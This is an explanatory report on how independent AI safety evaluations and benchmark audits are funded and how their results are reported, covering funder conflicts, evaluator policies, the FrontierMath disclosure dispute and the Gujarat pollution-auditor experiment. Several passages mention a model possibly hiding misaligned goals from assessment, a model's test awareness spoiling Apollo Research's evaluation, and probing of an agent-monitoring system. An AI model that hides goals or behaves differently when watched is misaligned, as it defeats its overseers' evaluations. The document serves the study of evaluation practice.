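# Funding Independent AI Safety Evaluations and Reporting Their Results

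## Independent evaluation, benchmark audits and the results they can have

An independent AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, a benchmark or a safety claim without being part of the developer or benchmark maker. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. EvalEval, a project that catalogues published test results, tells policy readers to treat a company's score on a safety benchmark as "a claim, not an audited fact".

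In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred full-time staff on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The nonprofits include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and the government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies such as Irregular also test what models can do in cyberattacks. Academic and other outside researchers work mostly from public material. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 of their evaluations alongside 186 reports from developers and found major gaps even in their combined coverage.

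*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes who relies on evaluation results: buyers who use benchmark scores as a stand-in for qualities they cannot judge themselves, funders who move capital toward high scorers, and regulators who see little of a model beyond its public record. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These evaluations do not certify that a model is safe, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too young for that.

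### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing a benchmark

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. In practice the word mostly means testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute uses automated question sets, tasks in which the model acts on its own (such as finding a hidden string on a target computer), manual probing by experts, and trials comparing people who have AI help with people who have only the usual tools.

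Much of the skill in evaluating a model lies in elicitation, the effort to get it to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators rewrite prompts, give the model software tools or train it further on similar tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, warns third-party evaluators in its guidance, *Best Practice*, that they may well underestimate what a model can do without this effort. A model's failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

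Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Among other things, Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. The first claim means little without the second, because an assessment that the model could evade would find nothing whether or not the model had such goals. A verifier therefore has to examine how the developer searched as well as what it found, and often needs confidential material to do so.

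Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They have whole companies in mind, but a benchmark can be examined in the same way. In a benchmark audit, the auditor checks whether the benchmark's items, answers, scoring and claims are sound, rather than running a model on it and reporting the score.

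*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) sorts benchmark faults into those in the instruction, the computing environment and the evaluation. The faults can be mundane. For example, a prompt tells the model to sort some records, but the test accepts only a descending order by a second key that isn't in the prompt. A task requires the model to read a project's history with a program that isn't installed on the test machine. A scorer rejects a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks they had flagged, average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, rose by 9.9%. Filtering of this kind also changed how models ranked against each other.

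Anyone can download a public benchmark and audit it, but testing an unreleased model or verifying a claim about a company's internal safeguards requires the developer's consent.

### Null, adverse and inconclusive results

A null result means that researchers looked for a defect, capability or difference and did not find one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports one from the company's own evaluation process, which included some outside testers. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. None of the 16 employees in an internal survey thought the model could do that job. But the model had exceeded most of the thresholds on the short tasks meant to rule the ability out, and Anthropic conceded that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is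 becoming increasingly difficult".

An adverse result is a finding of a fault in the benchmark, model or claim that a study examined. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks for AI agents, that found 12 defects. Some made tasks impossible to solve. The result is unusually firm because the benchmark's creators, who had the most reason to dispute it, later confirmed all 12 defects.

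A result is inconclusive when the study was too small, too short or too restricted in access to tell either way. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined five widely used safety benchmarks with two models, 200 items, one prompt template and a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Its scope statement makes no claim that any of the benchmarks is valid or invalid. More funding would not always solve the problem. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the Opus 4.6 system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results because the model showed too much awareness that it was being tested. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested does not count as a null result.

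One study can produce different kinds of results on different questions. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built from records of AI agents at work, reports that five members of its own team reviewed every record before release. They changed only a small number of the labels that mark a record as safe or unsafe, which is close to a null result. However, among the records they kept as unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the source of risk, the way the agent failed and the harm. A summary limited to one number could accurately report either finding.

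The phrase "negative result" is best avoided because it has two meanings that can refer to opposite outcomes. In statistics it usually means a null result, but in ordinary speech it means bad news, which is how Brundage and colleagues use it when they worry that somebody may have softened or withheld "negative findings". In a test for dangerous capabilities, the null result is that the evaluator found no such capability, which is what the developer hopes for. In a benchmark audit, the null result is that the auditor found no defect, which is what the benchmark maker hopes for. A developer whose model scored badly on a safety benchmark, however, may hope that an audit finds the benchmark faulty.

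### Two pressures on the same study

Researchers and journals favour striking findings, so a paper that reports a broken benchmark is easier to publish, and probably better for a career, than one that reports a sound benchmark. News outlets add to this bias. Dave and colleagues note that selective coverage strengthens some signals about AI and weakens others, although this is part of their model of the field and they did not measure it. There is little direct evidence of the bias from AI audits, but clinical research has a much longer record of null results that stayed unpublished.

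The AI literature does show that auditors have considerable discretion in how they produce and report results. *Auditing the Audit* argues that audit pipelines contain choices that readers never see, such as how to process the data and which version of an analysis to keep. An audit by Wang and colleagues, which covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, illustrates how much one choice can change a headline figure. They found major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. They reported the two figures separately, but an author who wanted a more striking number could have added them and written that about 41% of tasks have problems.

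Sponsors favour flattering findings. An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model needs the company's goodwill, which Brundage and colleagues see as an implicit pressure to avoid conclusions that could put access at risk. The pressure increases when the developer also pays for the evaluation, and some evaluators restrict whose money they take for that reason. The sponsor may also control what the public reads. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records an arrangement under which OpenAI publishes excerpts from an evaluator's report and has the final say over what goes into its system cards. This arrangement gives OpenAI an opportunity to soften findings, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

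A sponsor can make a flattering null result in a capability test more likely, without altering the report, by paying for a short test, because less elicitation makes the evaluator less likely to find a capability. The UK AI Security Institute's lightest tier of testing takes a few days and gives low confidence that the evaluator has seen the model's full ability, while its most intensive tier takes several weeks.

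Sponsors sometimes accept unfavorable results. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive later committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Adverse results have some value to a developer because it can fix weaknesses it learns about early. But this is one case, and Anthropic had agreed to host the pilot, so it is weak evidence of how a sponsor would respond to an unwelcome result just before a launch.

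The pressures on sponsor and researcher can push the same study in opposite directions. If a benchmark maker pays academics for an audit, the maker benefits from a short list of defects, while the academics benefit from a long one. These biases won't reliably cancel, because they may differ in size and they act at different moments. The researcher's bias acts when somebody decides whether a doubtful item counts as a defect, and the sponsor's when somebody decides how long the work lasts and what to publish. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which bias prevailed. If the sponsor is a rival benchmark maker, sponsor and researcher both benefit from a long list, and nobody involved has a reason to argue that a doubtful item is sound. A foundation that exists to reduce AI risks may also find an alarming result more useful than a dull one, even though it sells nothing.

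### A team with 700 items and no money

Suppose that a small team wants to audit a safety benchmark of 700 items. Each item consists of a request to a model and a rule for judging whether the response is safe. Developers quote scores on the benchmark in their system cards, and no outsider has checked the items. The team has no money yet. (The team, the benchmark and the arithmetic about them are an invented illustration.)

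The team cannot know in advance how many defects it will find, and the rates in published audits vary widely. Wang and colleagues found major issues in 42.2% of the tasks in safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest share of any field they covered. At that rate, about 295 of the 700 items would have major issues. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes QIMMA, an audit of fourteen benchmarks that removed at most 3.1% of the items from any one of them. At that maximum rate, the team would remove about 22 items.

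The benchmarks and the standards of proof differ. QIMMA had native speakers review the items flagged by an automated screen, whereas the 42.2% figure is based on an automated auditor's flags, some of which are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their tool against faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had fixed independently. It found 14 of 21, and 58.3% of its findings strictly matched a fix, which understates its precision because the maintainers' list was incomplete. A safety benchmark may also contain more items on which competent people disagree. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions an earlier audit, HLE-Verified, that kept a separate category for uncertain items, and the team would probably need one too.

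Suppose next that the team can check only 20 items, drawn at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 95 of the 700 items were faulty, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The benchmark could therefore still be badly flawed, so the result is inconclusive. If the team checked 300 items instead, and only six of the 700 were faulty, the sample would miss all six only about one time in thirty. Finding nothing would then be a null result worth reporting, provided that the reviewers can recognise a fault.

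The difference between those two outcomes is mostly a matter of money. The obvious people to ask for a count of the benchmark's errors have a stake in the answer, since the benchmark's maker would like a low number and a developer whose model scored badly would like a high one.

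## Choosing whose money to take

Foundations, private donors, governments and industry-backed funds pay for evaluation work, as do developers and benchmark makers. Each has its own interests, and a team that hopes for another grant has a reason to keep those interests in mind when it writes up its results.

The mapping study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched each of 519 evaluations to an evaluator and to that evaluator's funders. Only about 166 of the evaluations were not internal. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs among their funders, at a concentration significantly greater than chance would produce.

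Few foundations understand AI evaluation, so the same names would probably recur more often than chance predicts even if no funder had ever influenced a finding. Concentration still matters, because several evaluators can lose income at once when one large funder changes its priorities, and two evaluators who agree with each other may depend on the same foundation. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A confidential contract between a developer and an evaluator would not appear in it, so the true share of developer money could be higher than the disclosed share.

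Published donor lists show some of the overlap. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports METR and, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, has also paid for a pilot at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds both Epoch AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

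### Foundations, donors and regrantors

Foundations make the largest grants, and often the most flexible. Coefficient Giving has made nine grants to Epoch since June 2022, worth about $47.8 million in total. Most of the money was general support, which an organisation can spend on salaries or on work that nobody commissioned. A few grants had a narrower purpose, such as $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. The main general-support grants came about a year apart from April 2023 to April 2025, and the next, for $22.7 million, came in October 2026.

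The danger is depending on one funder to renew its grants. The other donations for which Epoch gives amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the itemised donations. That figure overstates the dependence, because Epoch also has contract income and smaller gifts that it does not itemise. Even so, no other donor on the list could replace the grants. AVERI was less exposed when it started in January 2026. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor made up a majority of its funding.

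A foundation that sells no AI models can still want a particular answer. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Those groups are in effect asking the government to create demand for their sister organisations. He expects opponents of regulation to use this connection, and he would prefer less mission-driven, commercial evaluators hired by bodies with no stake in the evaluation business. His objection is mainly about political credibility, and he gives no example of a foundation that changed a finding. His remedy would also make evaluators depend on customers instead of foundations.

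Personal ties can matter as much as institutional aims. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff take part in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. A benchmark auditor has a more specific problem if the foundation also paid for the benchmark, because a long list of defects would reflect badly on the foundation's grant-making.

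Gifts from individuals are usually smaller, and many are one-off. Epoch's list includes $600,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn in January 2025 and $100,000 from the researcher Carl Shulman in March 2023, each for general support. Small donors have even less control over how a recipient uses their money. For example, the donation platform that METR recommends in *Why donate?* passes gifts on in batches without restrictions. A recipient's dependence on individual donors becomes serious when one person gives a large share of its funding, or when a donor works for a company that the recipient tests.

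A regrantor distributes other people's money. Epoch received $200,000 for a benchmark pilot in January 2025 through Manifund, a platform for such grants. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of evaluation results. Grants of this size suit a single project and end with it. A team that expects no renewal has little reason to please the regrantor. But it has two sets of interests to check, because the regrantor and the original donor may each have a stake in the result.

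A pooled fund collects money from several contributors, and its administrator chooses the recipients, so no single contributor can easily reward or punish an evaluator. METR receives money from two such funds, run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden.

### Governments, industry funds and fees

Government money comes either as grants, which support work the recipient proposed, or as contracts, which buy a service the government specified. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* treats the two as separate ways of getting evaluations developed, alongside development by governments themselves and by AI companies. METR gets a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Epoch has consulted for the same office and for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

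A contract ends when the work is delivered, and the customer may want the results kept private. Epoch prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive topics. A government body can also fund an evaluator, work with it as a partner and run its own evaluations, as the UK AI Security Institute does with METR. METR would therefore have a conflict of interest if somebody asked it to audit one of the institute's benchmarks.

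Governments and foundations do not usually build the models under test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that both put more money into continuous evaluation of AI capabilities outside the leading developers. They name RAND among the organisations already doing such work, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation.

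Industry money can also reach evaluators through a fund. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The forum is an industry body for frontier AI developers. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the grants at first. The forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

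A pooled fund protects recipients by separating the people who choose the grants from the people who pay for them. The closure removed a layer of that separation, because an association of the companies that supplied much of the money now administers the fund. Nothing published about the fund suggests that the forum has favoured friendly evaluators, but recipients now have more reason to wonder who will read their next application.

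In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in the fund's second round of grants, chosen from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. The calls for proposals had gone out in late 2024, about a year before the announcement. The recipients included Apollo Research and SecureBio, two of the specialised evaluators that Brundage and colleagues list. Anthropic supports the fund, and a few months later Apollo was an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

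The grants pay for defined projects, such as Apollo's work on monitors for scheming AI agents, and not for an organisation's general running costs. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research into urgent bottlenecks, so an evaluator cannot count on the fund for lasting income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient too, and proposes a larger pool financed by developers.

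Developers also pay evaluators directly. Epoch's list of engagements includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Each fee covers a defined piece of work and ends when that work is done, but an evaluator with staff to pay will want another contract, and only a handful of customers could offer one.

### Three written policies

METR, AVERI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI have each published rules about developer money, and the rules differ.

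| | Cash from developers | Gifts from developers' staff | Free credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has accepted none | Accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies | Accepts them |
| AVERI | Refuses it from frontier AI companies | Refuses executives' gifts, accepts those of other employees | Accepts them |
| FAR.AI | Charges for services, up to 10% of its annual revenue | No rule in its consulting policy | No rule in its consulting policy |

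The strongest reason for METR's policy is that METR evaluates the companies themselves. Because it takes no money from developers, readers of its reports don't have to decide how much would be too much. METR also says that independent funding lets it choose the research it considers most promising. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts.

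The policy can make hiring harder for METR, which competes for researchers with the companies whose money it refuses. Barnes said fundraising partly limited its recruiting at a time when those companies' pay was rising steeply. Strict independence can therefore leave an evaluator with fewer people who can check a developer's arguments.

MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. AVERI accepts money from other employees because, it argues, they have seen the problem from inside. Its founder, Brundage, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that these donors "would love to see more accountability". An executive might also cancel an evaluator's access, which an ordinary engineer cannot do. But many employees of AI companies own shares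 in them, and an evaluator cannot know why a person gives, a problem that METR's rule avoids.

AVERI's donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, whose interest no rule about developers would catch. The company is an insurer that writes standards for AI and, according to Brundage, values audits as a way of checking compliance with them. It gains if auditing becomes common. It has no obvious reason to prefer a good or bad result for any particular model, so its conflict is milder than a developer's, but the conflict would matter in a study of whether audits are worth their price.

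In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it charges for-profit developers market rates, where practical, to avoid subsidising them. If a charity tests a rich company's model for free, its donors pay for something the company could afford. Epoch gives the same reason for charging at least as much as industry consultants. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so its donors bear the cost in return for published findings.

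FAR.AI's 10% cap on developer fees is meant to stop the fees from becoming a reason to please the payer. It allows one dollar from developers for every nine from elsewhere. For example, an organisation with $900,000 of other income could earn $100,000 in fees. If it then lost a $500,000 grant, the cap would fall to about $44,000, and it would have to give up more than half of its developer income when it most needed the money. The rule is therefore demanding for an established organisation and useless for a new one, whose first fee from a developer would be all of its revenue.

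The cap covers money from "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers", but it is hard to tell from this wording whether it covers the grant FAR.AI received as one of 11 recipients in the AI Safety Fund's second round. Philanthropists supplied part of the fund, and the money was for research rather than a service to a company, but an association of developers now administers the fund. A policy could resolve this by naming such funds and stating what fraction of a grant from them counts as developer money, before anyone has an incentive to favor a particular answer.

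For an evaluator that publishes judgements on developers, METR's rule is the easiest to defend and check. FAR.AI's rule makes more sense for an organisation that does a lot of other research and would otherwise be working for free. Neither rule covers everything an evaluator receives.

### Free credits and access

Developers charge for model use by the token, a small unit of text. API credits are prepaid use of a model through the interface that lets a customer's software call it. MINT lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as sources of AVERI's credits. METR describes its own supply as "significant free tokens".

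Credits for evaluating a company's own model are arguably harmless, since they cannot pay anyone's salary and the company is doing much the same as a manufacturer that sends a sample to a laboratory. But METR also uses tokens for research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several companies gave it continuing free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them, which amounts to general support in kind. She listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

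Accounts that count only cash also leave out credits. Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 from a foundation and uses credits from developers that would have cost $50,000. Developers then supply a quarter of its resources, even though none of its cash comes from them. If the credits stopped, the evaluator would have to shrink the study or find the money elsewhere.

Evaluators can get support for computing from sources other than AI developers. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for its computing budget, and a funder who worries about developers' credits can do the same for any evaluator that tests public models. No foundation can buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, so even a well-funded evaluator depends on the developer if it needs that access.

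METR has described this dependence in unusual detail. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could leave the project silently before approving what METR could disclose.

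METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the design, including the option of a silent exit. The same need affected smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful editor might cut such a claim, but a reader cannot tell whether METR also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies.

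METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows that any of them is wrong. Its admission is still good evidence that access creates pressure, because METR had little to gain by making it and had taken no fee for the assessment. Formal terms help somewhat. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said companies had given it non-public access and computing credits without any formal arrangements or access commitments. The 2026 pilot had written agreements, but a company could still decline to join the next one.

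AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which MINT reports took place in the summer of 2026, also involved no payment. The test ran on a secure machine in Google's cloud so that Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither party published a safety score. The pilot was meant to demonstrate a method, so the lack of a published score is not evidence of suppression. But the pilot shows that an evaluator can refuse all compensation and still produce findings that the public never reads.

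Free credits and access therefore both create dependence, but a grant can replace only the credits. The team with 700 public items can avoid both, because it doesn't need such access and can pay the ordinary price if it wants a language model to screen the items for faults.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over benchmark funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many of the mathematicians did not know. Epoch made OpenAI's support public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a strikingly high score on the benchmark for its model o3. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the support earlier.

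The known facts do not establish that OpenAI cheated, though the case is sometimes told that way. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But when the o3 score came out, outsiders did not know that OpenAI had the problems, so they had no reason to ask about such an agreement. The secrecy also took a choice away from the mathematicians who contributed problems, since some might have been happy to write them for a public test but unwilling to write them for OpenAI.

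Epoch has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its funding page now lists OpenAI by name, with the purpose and year of each engagement. Other funders of FrontierMath include Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements, and Schmidt Sciences, which supported a pilot of a related set of open problems.

OpenAI remained a client of Epoch, which lists two engagements with the company in 2026, one for a verifier for the open problems and one for a FrontierMath data audit. The audit was not independent, because Epoch makes the benchmark and OpenAI's models are scored on it. It may still have been a good audit, since Epoch knows the problems best and OpenAI has practical reasons to want faulty items found. Unlike in 2024, a reader can see who was involved.

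Epoch discloses amounts for nearly all the large donations it lists but none for its paid engagements, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can learn that OpenAI is a repeat client, but not how much money Epoch would lose if OpenAI left. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. Few funding policies mention investments, although an evaluator that owns shares in AI companies has a financial interest in their success even if it takes no money from them.

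### A procedure for the team

The team can settle most of these questions before it applies for funding. It is better to do this early, because a team that writes its rules after receiving an offer tends to write rules that let it accept.

1. **List who gains from each result.** For the 700-item benchmark, the list includes its maker, rival benchmark makers and every developer with a score on it. None of them should pay for the audit if anyone else will.
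2. **Look behind the payer.** Ask a fund who contributes to it and who chooses the recipients. Ask a foundation whether it paid for the benchmark. Ask a large individual donor about their employer and their holdings in AI companies.
3. **Write the policy down and publish it.** It should cover cash, employees' gifts, credits, industry-backed funds and the team's own investments. If it contains a percentage, it should state what counts toward the total. Credits should count at list price.
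4. **Imagine each source withdrawing halfway.** If the team could not finish and publish without it, the source has real power over the audit, whatever the contract says. The team could then ask for more of the money in advance, find a second funder or plan a smaller audit.
5. **Refuse any payer who wants to stay secret.** This would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. The team should also refuse terms that stop it from telling its reviewers who is paying.

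Under this procedure, the invented team's best choice is a project grant from a foundation or regrantor with no tie to the benchmark, or equally a grant from a pooled philanthropic fund. An industry-backed fund is a weaker choice because its contributors may include developers who quote the benchmark in their system cards, but the team could accept a grant from one if it had no other offer and disclosed the contributors. If the team finds no acceptable funder, a smaller audit funded by small donations is better than a full one funded by the benchmark's maker.

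The team then has to tell readers what it decided. The statement in the report by Sarma and colleagues is a useful starting point. It records that RAND initiated the research independently, names the kinds of income that paid for it, and says that clients, donors and grantors have no influence over findings. It leaves the donors' names to a separate web page, though, and a reader cannot check an assurance about influence. Facts about who could have changed the report are easier to verify, because they are in the contract. A fuller statement for the invented audit might read:

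> *Funding and interests.* The (name) Foundation paid for this audit with a grant of (amount) for work from (date) to (date). We chose the benchmark and proposed the audit. The foundation told us that it has not funded the benchmark and holds no direct investments in companies whose models we discuss. It could not change, delay or stop this report. We accepted no money from AI developers, their employees or the benchmark's maker. (Developer) gave us API credits worth (amount) at list price, which we used to screen items for possible faults. The credits were (number)% of the total value of the cash and credits we received. We needed only public access to the models. One of us worked for (developer) until (date). None of us owns shares in an AI company, except possibly through diversified funds. We declined an offer of funding from (company), which quotes this benchmark in its system cards.

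The team should delete or rewrite any sentence that is not true of the actual audit. It will already know most of what goes in the first paragraph on the day the grant begins, and it should send that paragraph to the people it asks to review items. Like the FrontierMath contributors, they may care whom they are working for.

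## What happens when the audited company pays the auditor

The team with 700 public items can turn down the benchmark maker's money, but an evaluator of unreleased models has few possible customers besides the developers. Audited companies usually pay their auditors in other industries too. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

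### Why a fixed fee is not enough

To use invented figures, suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 for an annual test, whatever the result. But if a harsh report would cut the evaluator's chance of another contract from 90% to 50%, it would cost the evaluator $80,000 in expected income next year. Both sides can work this out, so the developer doesn't have to threaten anything.

The developer can also end the evaluator's access, which is a risk even for METR, which takes no fee. Other developers read the report too, and an evaluator with a reputation for leniency may win their business. An evaluator can be lenient without intending to. Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

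Credit ratings offer some evidence that the prospect of future business can influence an evaluator's findings. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront, so that an issuer could not withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. But the issuer could still take its next contract elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, so something else about those companies could explain the pattern.

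### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

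Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened under rules that looked strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

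Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other 240, the control group, kept the old one.

For each plant in the new system, the researchers drew an auditor at random from those who had volunteered. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so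 average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants without warning the auditors, and found that auditors under the old system were reporting false readings. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

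| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extent to which auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Because the same firms were more honest when the plant could not choose them, the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the new system doesn't explain the result.

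The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits barely moved, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

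The pollution result is weaker than the honesty result. It depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by almost half. The plants' records of violations gave the researchers reason to think those readings were genuine.

#### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. A funder therefore cannot learn from the experiment how much each contributed.

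Pollution readings in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed that year. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at control plants, which suggests that checking had an effect of its own. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

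They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep making up numbers. Without random assignment, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor even if a pool paid. And random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. The Gujarat experiment therefore supports pooled funding combined with random assignment and back-checks, not pooled funding alone.

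### How far Gujarat applies to AI

Auditors have an incentive to please repeat clients whatever those clients make, so the same incentive should affect AI evaluators. The remedies used in other industries are harder to apply to AI evaluation.

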